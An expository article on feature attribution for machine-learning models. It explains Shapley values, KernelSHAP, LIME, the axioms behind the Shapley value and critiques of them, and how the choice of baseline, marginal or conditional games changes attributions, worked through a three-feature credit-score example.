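# Shapley Values and KernelSHAP: Feature Attribution and Its Extension to Interactions

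## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to features?

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features, giving each feature a number for its share. Shapley values are one widely used set of shares, and they come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can split what they earn together. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Because it has worked well for single features, researchers have built similar regressions for the joint effects of several features, expecting the approach to work there too.

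A model here is a function that takes a list of features, which are measured properties of a case, and returns a number such as a probability or a score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The prediction alone gives a doctor little information, but she can compare a short list of weighted symptoms with what she knows about flu. In this case, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a numerical example. About 32% of the passengers in a Titanic data set survived, and a model gives one passenger, a woman in third class, a 67% chance of survival. Her sex accounts for the whole rise, while her class and, slightly, her age as an adult lower the prediction. The attributions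 have to account for the difference between the starting point, when nothing about the passenger is known, and the prediction for her.

Attribution is narrower than explanation in the everyday sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates it from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods do not show this without added assumptions about how the data arose. The methods also disagree with each other. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of the disagreement comes from choices made in each method before anything is computed.

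### A credit score with three features

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant on income (A), repayment history (B) and length of employment (C). With all three available, the score is 48 points above the model's starting point. How many of the 48 points belong to income?

Removing one feature, such as income, and measuring how far the score falls can be badly misleading, because it can miss features that matter together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of the two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so by this test neither value matters, although together they settle the result. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), describe a similar problem with a classifier that approves only people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person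 on a low income, changing either feature alone leaves the decision the same. They also tested how common this is with a classifier trained on census-type records to predict income. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence on the outcome.

So one has to look at sets of features. A coalition is a subset S of the features, treated as present while the others are treated as absent. A value function v, also called a game, gives each coalition a number v(S), usually the model's output when only the features in S are available. How a model can produce an output with features missing is a real difficulty, and the answer changes the attributions, but for now v can be an abstract rule. With n features in the full set N there are 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. For the credit score that makes eight:

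| Coalition S | Value v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A (income) | 10 |
| B (repayment history) | 20 |
| C (length of employment) | 0 |
| A and B | 42 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A, B and C | 48 |

The empty coalition has value 0 because the scores here count from the starting point.

The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in value when it joins a coalition, v(S with i) − v(S). Income adds 10 points when it comes first, 22 when repayment history is already there (42 − 20), and 28 when both other features are (48 − 20). The table therefore has no single entry for "the effect of income". Length of employment adds 6 points when both other features are present and nothing otherwise. If each feature is credited with what it adds on its own, the credits total 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 points, which is 18 too few. If each is credited with what the score loses when it is removed from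 the full set, they total 28 + 38 + 6 = 72, which is 24 too many.

The mismatch comes from interactions. An interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that remains after subtracting the effects of its members and smaller subgroups. Income and repayment history are worth 10 and 20 separately and 42 together, so 12 points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the model gives more weight to a high income when the person has repaid past loans. Adding length of employment to either feature alone changes nothing, so those two pairs have no interaction. The full set is worth 48. Single features and pairs account for 10 + 20 + 12 = 42 of that, and the remaining 6 points appear only when all three features are present.

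Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this recursion to define a group's interaction as the group's value minus the interactions of every smaller group inside it. These interactions are the game's Möbius coefficients, written m(T) for a group T, and a coalition's value is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. In the example, m(A) = 10, m(B) = 20, m(AB) = 12, m(ABC) = 6, and the rest are zero. Coefficients can be negative. In "1 OR 1", someone who sees neither value, and thinks each equally likely to be 0 or 1, gives the result a 3/4 chance of being 1. Seeing either value raises that chance to 1, a gain of 1/4, and seeing the other as well adds nothing. The separate gains add up to 1/2 but the joint gain is only 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. Redundant features have negative interactions like this one, and the removal test gives neither feature any credit.

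A first-order attribution gives one number to each feature and none to groups of features. For the credit score, it must reduce the table to three numbers, so the 12 points and the 6 points have to be assigned to individual features. One way is to add the features one at a time, as Datta and colleagues picture players entering a room, and credit each with the points it adds. The credit then depends on the order. Income gets 10 points if it enters first and 28 if it enters last, and nothing in the model makes one order more correct than another. The Shapley value therefore averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

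### Additive explanations and LIME

There is another way to arrive at one number per feature, which is to replace the model, near the case in question, with something simple enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such a replacement an explanation model, and they define an additive explanation as one of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

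where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the output with everything absent, and φᵢ is what feature i adds. In an additive explanation a feature adds the same amount whoever else is there. No choice of the four numbers φ₀, φ_A, φ_B and φ_C can reproduce the table, since income would have to be worth 10, 22 and 28 at once. An additive explanation of a model with interactions is always an approximation, and the person who builds it has to decide which errors matter most.

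LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a set of weights to make that decision. It only requires querying the model, and it works as follows.

1. Describe the case by components that a person can recognise as present or absent. For a text these are its words. For an image they are patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys out the absent ones.
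2. Draw random subsets of the components, rebuild an input from each subset, and record the model's output for it.
3. Give each of these altered inputs a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the user sets. Inputs close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a linear function of the presence variables by weighted least squares, which means minimising the squared errors after multiplying each by its weight. To keep the result readable, LIME first selects a fixed number of components and fits only those.

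LIME uses the coefficients as its explanation of the prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Nobody should rely on this classifier, but its accuracy alone did not reveal the problem. Finding such problems is a good reason to use attribution even when the numbers are rough.

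How rough they are depends partly on σ, as the credit score example shows. Suppose we skip the selection step, use each of the eight coalitions once, and let distance grow with the number of absent features. If σ is very large, all coalitions count equally, and the best linear fit gives income 17.5, repayment history 27.5 and length of employment 1.5, with φ₀ = −4.5. The fitted score for the applicant is then 42, although the model's output is 48. As σ shrinks towards zero, only the full set and the three coalitions that lack one feature still affect the fit. The coefficients become 28, 38 and 6, the same figures as in the removal test, and they add up to 72. The coefficient for length of employment is now four times as large, although the model is the same.

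Ribeiro and colleagues chose the exponential form and its width by judgement. Lundberg and Lee object that with such heuristic choices the fit does not return the Shapley values, and that the attributions can fail to add up to the prediction, as they do here. That objection assumes that attributions should add up to the prediction, but a user who only wants to know which words to look at may not care. Ribeiro and colleagues concede a different limit, in the components rather than the weights. If a model labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of present and absent patches can show that.

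### Why anyone has to estimate

With three features, one can fill in the whole table. With 20 there are just over a million coalitions, and with 30 more than a billion. Each value takes at least one call to the model. At a millisecond per call, filling in the table for 30 features would take about twelve days for one applicant's prediction.

In practice, we compute the values of only some coalitions and estimate the attributions from those. The budget is the number of coalitions whose value an estimator may compute. Two estimators with the same budget can differ in bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true attribution and the average estimate over many runs. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so either can make an estimator inaccurate.

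Suppose the target is again income's average contribution over all arrival orders. One estimator draws an order at random and records what income adds, which is 10 in three of the six possible orders, 22 in one and 28 in two. A single draw may be far off, but the draws average out to the target, so this estimator is unbiased with considerable variance. Another estimator always puts income first. It has no variance because it returns 10 every time, but it is biased, and repeating it more often won't reduce the error.

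Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method averages m random draws for each feature. Each draw takes a random order of the features and a random second case to supply values for the absent ones, then computes the difference between the model's outputs with and without the feature of interest. The average is an unbiased estimate with variance σᵢ²/m, where σᵢ² is the variance of a single draw for feature i (unrelated to LIME's width). Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, σᵢ² is at most 1, and in that worst case about 65,000 draws per feature keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true values, however many features the model has.

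Real models were less demanding than that. The largest variance for any feature across the 23 data sets was 0.44, and in tests where the exact answer could be computed, around a thousand draws per feature gave a reasonably low error. The total number of draws still grows with the number of features, because the procedure draws new samples for each one. On a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

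LIME also has sampling error, since it fits its linear model to random subsets. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### How Shapley values came to machine learning

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*), and economists and political scientists adopted it long before it was used to explain black-box models. Statisticians arrived at the same calculation while trying to divide a regression's R², the share of variation it explains, among correlated predictors. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the idea of averaging over orderings to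 a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, explicitly applied the Shapley value to this problem, but Grömping says they "reinvented" the approach, and Pintér, in *Regression games*, also finds their results only partly new. These methods described a whole regression, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions, first for classifiers and then also for regression models in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014). In 2016, Datta and colleagues, who were concerned with decisions about credit, jobs and policing, independently developed a sampling scheme nearly identical to theirs. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, these Shapley-based methods and two techniques for neural networks all produce additive explanations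 of the same form. They also found weights that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly, and they built the KernelSHAP estimator on them.

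## What are Shapley values, and why use them?

With n features there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders in which they could be added, and the Shapley value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all of them:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P with i) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over the orders and P is the set of features that come before i. For the credit score there are six orders:

| Order | Income (A) adds | Repayment history (B) adds | Length of employment (C) adds |
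|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 18 | 28 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 48, so the averages do too.

Several of these orders repeat the same calculation, because what a feature adds depends on which features came before it and not on their sequence. Suppose the features before i form the set S. They can stand in |S|! sequences, and the features after i can stand in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders therefore have S in front of i. Grouping the orders by S turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions:

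φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over all coalitions without i. With three features the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Income gets 10/3 + 22/6 + 10/6 + 28/3 = 18, as before.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here, "at random" means drawing a coalition size between 0 and n − 1, each equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size from the other features. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, and the 92,378 coalitions of size 10 together have the same weight. If all coalitions were equally likely instead, the result would be the Banzhaf value, another index from the study of voting. For the credit score, the Banzhaf values are 17.5,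 27.5 and 1.5, which match the coefficients of the linear fit with equal weights and add up to only 46.5.

### Four axioms and a proof

Why prefer one average to the other? The usual defence is a list of properties, called axioms, that a division of v(N) should have.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(empty coalition).
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
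- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties. Machine learning researchers still rely on this result. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Shapley values the only feature attribution method with these properties.

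Each axiom excludes at least one other way of assigning credit. The removal test, which gave 28, 38 and 6 for the credit score, satisfies symmetry and the null player axiom but fails efficiency, as *llmSHAP* (2025) proves in a study of explanations for language models. Giving every feature 16 points fails only the null player axiom, since a useless feature would also get a full share. Always adding the features in the order A, B, C gives 10, 32 and 6 and fails only symmetry. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a rule that fails additivity. It gives null features nothing and splits the total equally among the rest.

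The proof that only one rule survives uses the Möbius coefficients. Besides the recursion, there is a direct formula for them,

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S),

where S runs over all subsets of T. For the three features together this is 48 − 42 − 10 − 20 + 10 + 20 + 0 − 0 = 6.

Now let u_T be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Any game whose empty coalition is worth 0 is the sum of the games m(T)·u_T. In one of these simple games, the axioms leave no choice. A feature outside T adds nothing, so it gets zero. Any two members of T are interchangeable, because neither adds anything while the other is missing, so they get equal shares. The shares must total m(T), so each member gets m(T)/|T|. Additivity then combines the simple games:

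φᵢ = Σ m(T)/|T|, over all groups T that contain i.

So at most one rule satisfies the axioms, and the average over orders is that rule. Within any order, the contributions add up to v(N) − v(empty coalition), since the values in between cancel. A null feature contributes zero in every order, and contributions in a sum of two games add. Swapping two features in every order gives the same set of orders, so interchangeable features have the same average. The average also splits each m(T) equally among the members of T, because m(T) enters the total when the last member of T arrives, and each member is last equally often.

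For the credit score, income gets 10 + 12/2 + 6/3 = 18, repayment history gets 20 + 12/2 + 6/3 = 28, and length of employment gets 6/3 = 2. A model with no interactions, in which the three features were worth 18, 28 and 2, would have the same Shapley values, so you can't tell from the 2 that length of employment contributes only through a three-way interaction. A feature's effect alone and its share of an interaction can also cancel. If a feature is worth 6 alone and has an interaction of −12 with one other feature, its Shapley value is 6 − 12/2 = 0, yet adding it always changes the output, by +6 without the other feature and by −6 with it.

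A user who wants to explain one prediction from one model does not need the axioms to hold for every possible game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that they need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of v, where a subgame ignores all features outside some chosen coalition. The proof above uses only these games, because every m(T)·u_T is such a combination.

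### Monotonicity in place of additivity

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the same rule without assuming additivity or the null player axiom. He assumed monotonicity instead, which means that if a game changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

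Symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity allow only one division, the Shapley value, and the proof is by induction on the number of non-zero Möbius coefficients. If a feature's contributions are the same in two games, monotonicity applies in both directions, so its share must be the same too. When there are no non-zero coefficients, every coalition is worth 0, and symmetry and efficiency give each feature 0. Otherwise, a feature outside some group T with a non-zero coefficient would contribute the same amounts if that coefficient were set to 0, so its share equals its share in a simpler game, where the division is already determined. Features that belong to every such group are interchangeable, so they must split the remainder equally.

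Splitting the total equally among non-null features fails here. If A contributes 10 points and B contributes 2, each gets 6. If C, which used to contribute nothing, starts to add 3 points of its own, the total becomes 15 and each feature gets 5. A's share falls even though its contribution hasn't changed.

Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem to additive explanations, using three properties. Local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency, requires φ₀ plus the attributions to equal the model's output for the case. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature the case lacks, such as a word that does not occur in the text. Consistency is monotonicity applied to two models. They conclude that only Shapley values have all three properties and regard Young's symmetry axiom as redundant.

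The three properties single out the Shapley value only if symmetry is added back. Without it, the fixed order A, B, C also qualifies, because its attributions add up to 48 and no feature's credit falls when its contributions rise. Some researchers deliberately drop symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders in which causes precede their effects.

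### Two small studies of human judgement

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and explained a simple model to them.

In one study, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. A symptom adds 5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the two. In the other study, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned a profit in dollars equal to the highest score. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the men. The top scorer adds $5 if he arrives before the second man and $1 if he arrives after him, so his Shapley value is $3. The second man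 adds $4 if he arrives before the top scorer and nothing if he arrives after him, so his is $2. The third man always adds nothing, so his is $0.

The researchers report that people's answers agreed much more with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. But they compared the methods with the most common answer in each group and did not report how many people gave it. In the sickness study, any efficient and symmetric rule gives 1 and 1, so the result cannot favour Shapley values over an equal split. The profit game is a better test, since splitting equally between the two men who contributed would give $2.50 each. Still, it is a single game, and asking people to divide a fixed sum built efficiency into the task.

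Agreement about toy games also doesn't show whether Shapley values help people who work with real models. Kumar and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP software but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

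### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Game theorists have also questioned additivity. Osborne and Rubinstein, in a 1994 textbook that Kumar and colleagues quote, call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". If two partners run two businesses, the sum of the games is both businesses together. The sum of two prediction models does not always have such a clear meaning. It does for a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and additivity makes its attributions the sums of the trees' attributions. It is harder to say why the axiom should matter for a model that is not a sum.

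Kumar and colleagues compare two cases. The first is a linear model with independent features and coefficients βᵢ. The Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which fits most people's idea of importance. The equal-split rule would give every non-null feature the same share however different the coefficients were, so the researchers grant that additivity seems necessary for linear models. The second case is a model that multiplies its d features together, where the features are independent and average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is a single Möbius coefficient and each feature gets f(x)/d whatever its value.

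Suppose the three features in such a model are 10, 1 and 1. The output is 10, and each feature gets an attribution of 10/3. Raising the first feature by one unit increases the output to 11, whereas raising either of the others by one unit increases it to 20. The equal attributions don't reflect this difference. They are still hard to fault as a division of credit, because the model produces none of the output unless all three features are present.

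Young's theorem weakens the objection to additivity, because any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity is also additive. Monotonicity is easy to justify, since a developer comparing two versions of a model would be puzzled if a feature contributed more everywhere in the new version but got a lower score. Efficiency is harder to defend. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the Shapley value as a normative answer to what each player should be paid. Payments have to come out of a fixed sum, but an explanation doesn't have to divide one up. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed has no obvious reason to require that the answers add up to the prediction.

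Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value is +2. A score of 2 is the highest possible, so any change to x lowers it. But because the person's x is above average and its attribution is positive, someone could wrongly conclude that raising x further would increase the score.

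### When attributions do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this kind of example into a theorem that covers every complete and linear attribution method. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output over a baseline, the distribution of inputs used for comparison. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input being explained.

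Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the case, for instance that the output rises with feature j or that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the worst model that fits the true hypothesis. They prove that with a complete and linear method, specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1. A user can already reach 1 by ignoring the attributions and rejecting the first hypothesis with a fixed probability.

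A model with one feature illustrates the idea behind the proof. If the model outputs 5 for the case and 3 on average over the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 2. Now take two models that both output 5 for the case, one rising near it and the other falling. As long as some of the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood, we can adjust each model's outputs there until its baseline average is 3. Both models then get an attribution of 2, even though they behave in opposite ways near the case. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because we can build models that respond to feature j alone.

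The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement, but the theorem does not apply if, for example, the user knows that the model is linear. It also covers only the worst case, and a method that fails on some strange model can still be useful on ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a baseline that meets a mild condition, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

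They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. They used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and, as a separate task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope at the test case itself, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was near chance on images.

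The experiment on raising or lowering a feature is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the researchers took a larger attribution as a sign that the feature should go up. That is a mistake even in a linear model, where the attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) is negative for a below-average feature with a positive coefficient, although raising the feature would raise the prediction. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] would recover βᵢ exactly. Some of the poor results may therefore come from a naive reading that many users share, and not from a lack of information in the attributions. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which allows any decision rule.

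Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and running the model instead. This always works with enough runs, but it can take many. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together.

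### A question of division

Some researchers find the theorem unsurprising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, summarises it as showing that linear explanations cannot capture highly non-linear models. The result is stronger than that, since the proof needs only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. The paper also adds its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and concludes that the remedy is to attribute to groups. *VARSHAP* (2025) accepts Bilodeau and colleagues' diagnosis. It warns that SHAP values may reflect average effects across the population and mislead doctors about patients who respond differently, and it proposes a variant based on variance to make the attributions more local.

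Two papers make a related criticism but define importance differently. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. It proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. Both results concern exact Shapley values, so better estimation would not help. Whether these values are errors depends on what they are used for. A feature can shift the average output without appearing in any such rule, and because Shapley values divide the output among the features, that shift has to be credited somewhere.

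The best reply to these objections is that Shapley values divide an amount, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a change. In the terms Kumar and colleagues use, they answer "Why this output rather than the average output?" Even that comparison can be awkward, because there may be no actual case with the average output. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) separates the two tasks by setting up a new game for people who want to know how to reach a different outcome. The players are small steps from the current input towards the desired one, and the resulting change in output is divided among them. The paper also compares the Shapley value with other linear, efficient and symmetric rules, which need not satisfy the null player axiom. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that when methods disagree, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

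This reply defends the mathematics but limits the applications. In one study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be relaxed, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The cancellation example above shows why that inference is unsafe. Likewise, the credit applicant can take 18 points as income's share of the 48, but to find out how a higher income would change her score, she needs someone to run the model again with that income.

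## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

A trained model needs a value for every feature. The lender's model cannot score an applicant on income alone, so someone had to decide what to enter for repayment history and length of employment to get the table's 10 points for income by itself. The axioms do not settle this choice because they apply only once v is defined, and estimators take v as given. Sarpong and Commey think this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

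One way to avoid the problem is to train a separate model for every coalition, using only the features in it. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague did this in 2009. With 20 features, this takes about a million models, and the attributions describe all of those models together, not just the one that made the prediction. Most methods keep the model fixed and fill in values for the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the main ways of doing so. Below, x is the case to explain, x_S is its values on the features in S, and X is a case drawn at random from the data.

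- Baseline game: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). The absent features take their values from one fixed reference case b.
- Marginal game: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The absent features take their values from a randomly drawn case, whatever x_S is, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional game: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over cases that have the same values as x on the features in S.

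To value income alone in the baseline game, the lender combines the applicant's income with the repayment and employment record of one typical applicant. The marginal game instead averages over the records of all past applicants, and the conditional game averages only over those with the same income. The marginal and conditional averages differ if, for example, high earners have typically been in their jobs longer than other people.

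Because Shapley values are additive, marginal attributions are the average of the baseline attributions over reference cases drawn from the data. The marginal and conditional games are the same if the features are independent. Some researchers call the marginal game "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for a different scheme, which draws the values of absent features from a causal model of the data.

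Even the marginal game has two versions. The formula above takes all the absent features from the same random case, so they keep their relationships with each other. Datta and colleagues draw each absent feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with f = x₁x₂, where the two features are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if the features come from the same case and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the attributions must therefore add up to 0.5 in the first version and 0.75 in the second.

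### A feature and its exact copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the games with a very small model. Let f = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the case to explain is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference case for the baseline game, the coalitions have these values:

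| Coalition | Baseline game | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional games differ only in the value they assign to x₂ on its own. The marginal game draws x₁ independently of x₂, so fixing x₂ = 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5. In the conditional game, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The first feature added therefore contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each averages 0.25.

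This doesn't violate the null player axiom. The axiom concerns features that add nothing to v, and x₂ adds something to the conditional v, although it adds nothing to f. People who cite the axioms in favour of Shapley values usually have the model in mind, but the guarantee carries over to the model only if v preserves the relevant property.

The conditional game also contains an interaction that the model lacks. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 in the conditional game and zero in the marginal game. The coefficient is negative because the features are redundant. So whether two features interact can depend on how absent features get their values, even when the model uses only one of the two.

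### Unrealistic inputs or unused features

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional game. They suggest computing these values by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional game into the marginal one. KernelSHAP software does this by default. For each coalition, it keeps the case's values for the features that are present, copies the rest from rows of the training data, and averages the model's outputs. If the user supplies a single reference row, this becomes the baseline game. The default therefore departs from the definition whenever features are dependent, as they are in almost any real data set. Researchers disagree about whether the default or the definition needs correcting.

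*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues for correcting the computation. If v(S) is supposed to be the prediction when only the features in S are known, it argues, the conditional expectation is the natural choice because it minimizes expected squared error. Copying values from other rows can also create unrealistic combinations, such as an applicant with thirty years of employment and a trainee's income. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output on combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance.

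In the copied-feature example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur in the data, so the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ always give the same output there. The marginal game gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second, because it also runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional game gives both models the same attributions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises baseline and marginal games more generally for overemphasising a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure. This is a serious concern for a neural network, whose behaviour on (1, 0) may be an accident of training.

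Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's regression and changed only how it fills in absent features. One of their methods gives more weight to training rows that resemble the case on its present features. Another fits a normal distribution to the data and samples from it. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their methods were more accurate than the original KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a test with ten skewed features, the original's mean absolute error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for a method that used similar rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

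However, they measured these errors against exact conditional Shapley values. The results show that the new methods estimate the conditional game much better, which is useful to anyone who wants that game, but not that it is the right one. Someone who prefers the marginal game could read most of the 1.182 as the distance between two different targets. The researchers also compared their method with the original on a mortgage-default model with 28 features. The results nearly matched for two features that were almost independent of the others, but were very different for a customer's highest checking account balance, which depends strongly on many other features.

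Janzing and colleagues would keep the computation and correct the definition. They distinguish the applicant's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, income and length of employment may have common causes, but anyone can enter a different income and leave the other numbers alone. The inputs are the causes of the output in this technical sense, and the effect of setting some of them, written with Judea Pearl's "do" operator, is

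E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal game. It requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer. On this view, the assumption of independence was a poor reason for a correct procedure, and attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates, including the one by Aas and colleagues, make it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi also criticise the conditional game, partly for practical reasons. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional game also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. If the model were forbidden to use one of these seven, an auditor could wrongly conclude that it had. In a made-up example, the model is f = 100x + y and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The attribution of y is about +16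 when x = 1 and y = 0, but about −8 when both are 1, although a higher y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y = 0 reveals that x = 1, which adds 100 to the output.

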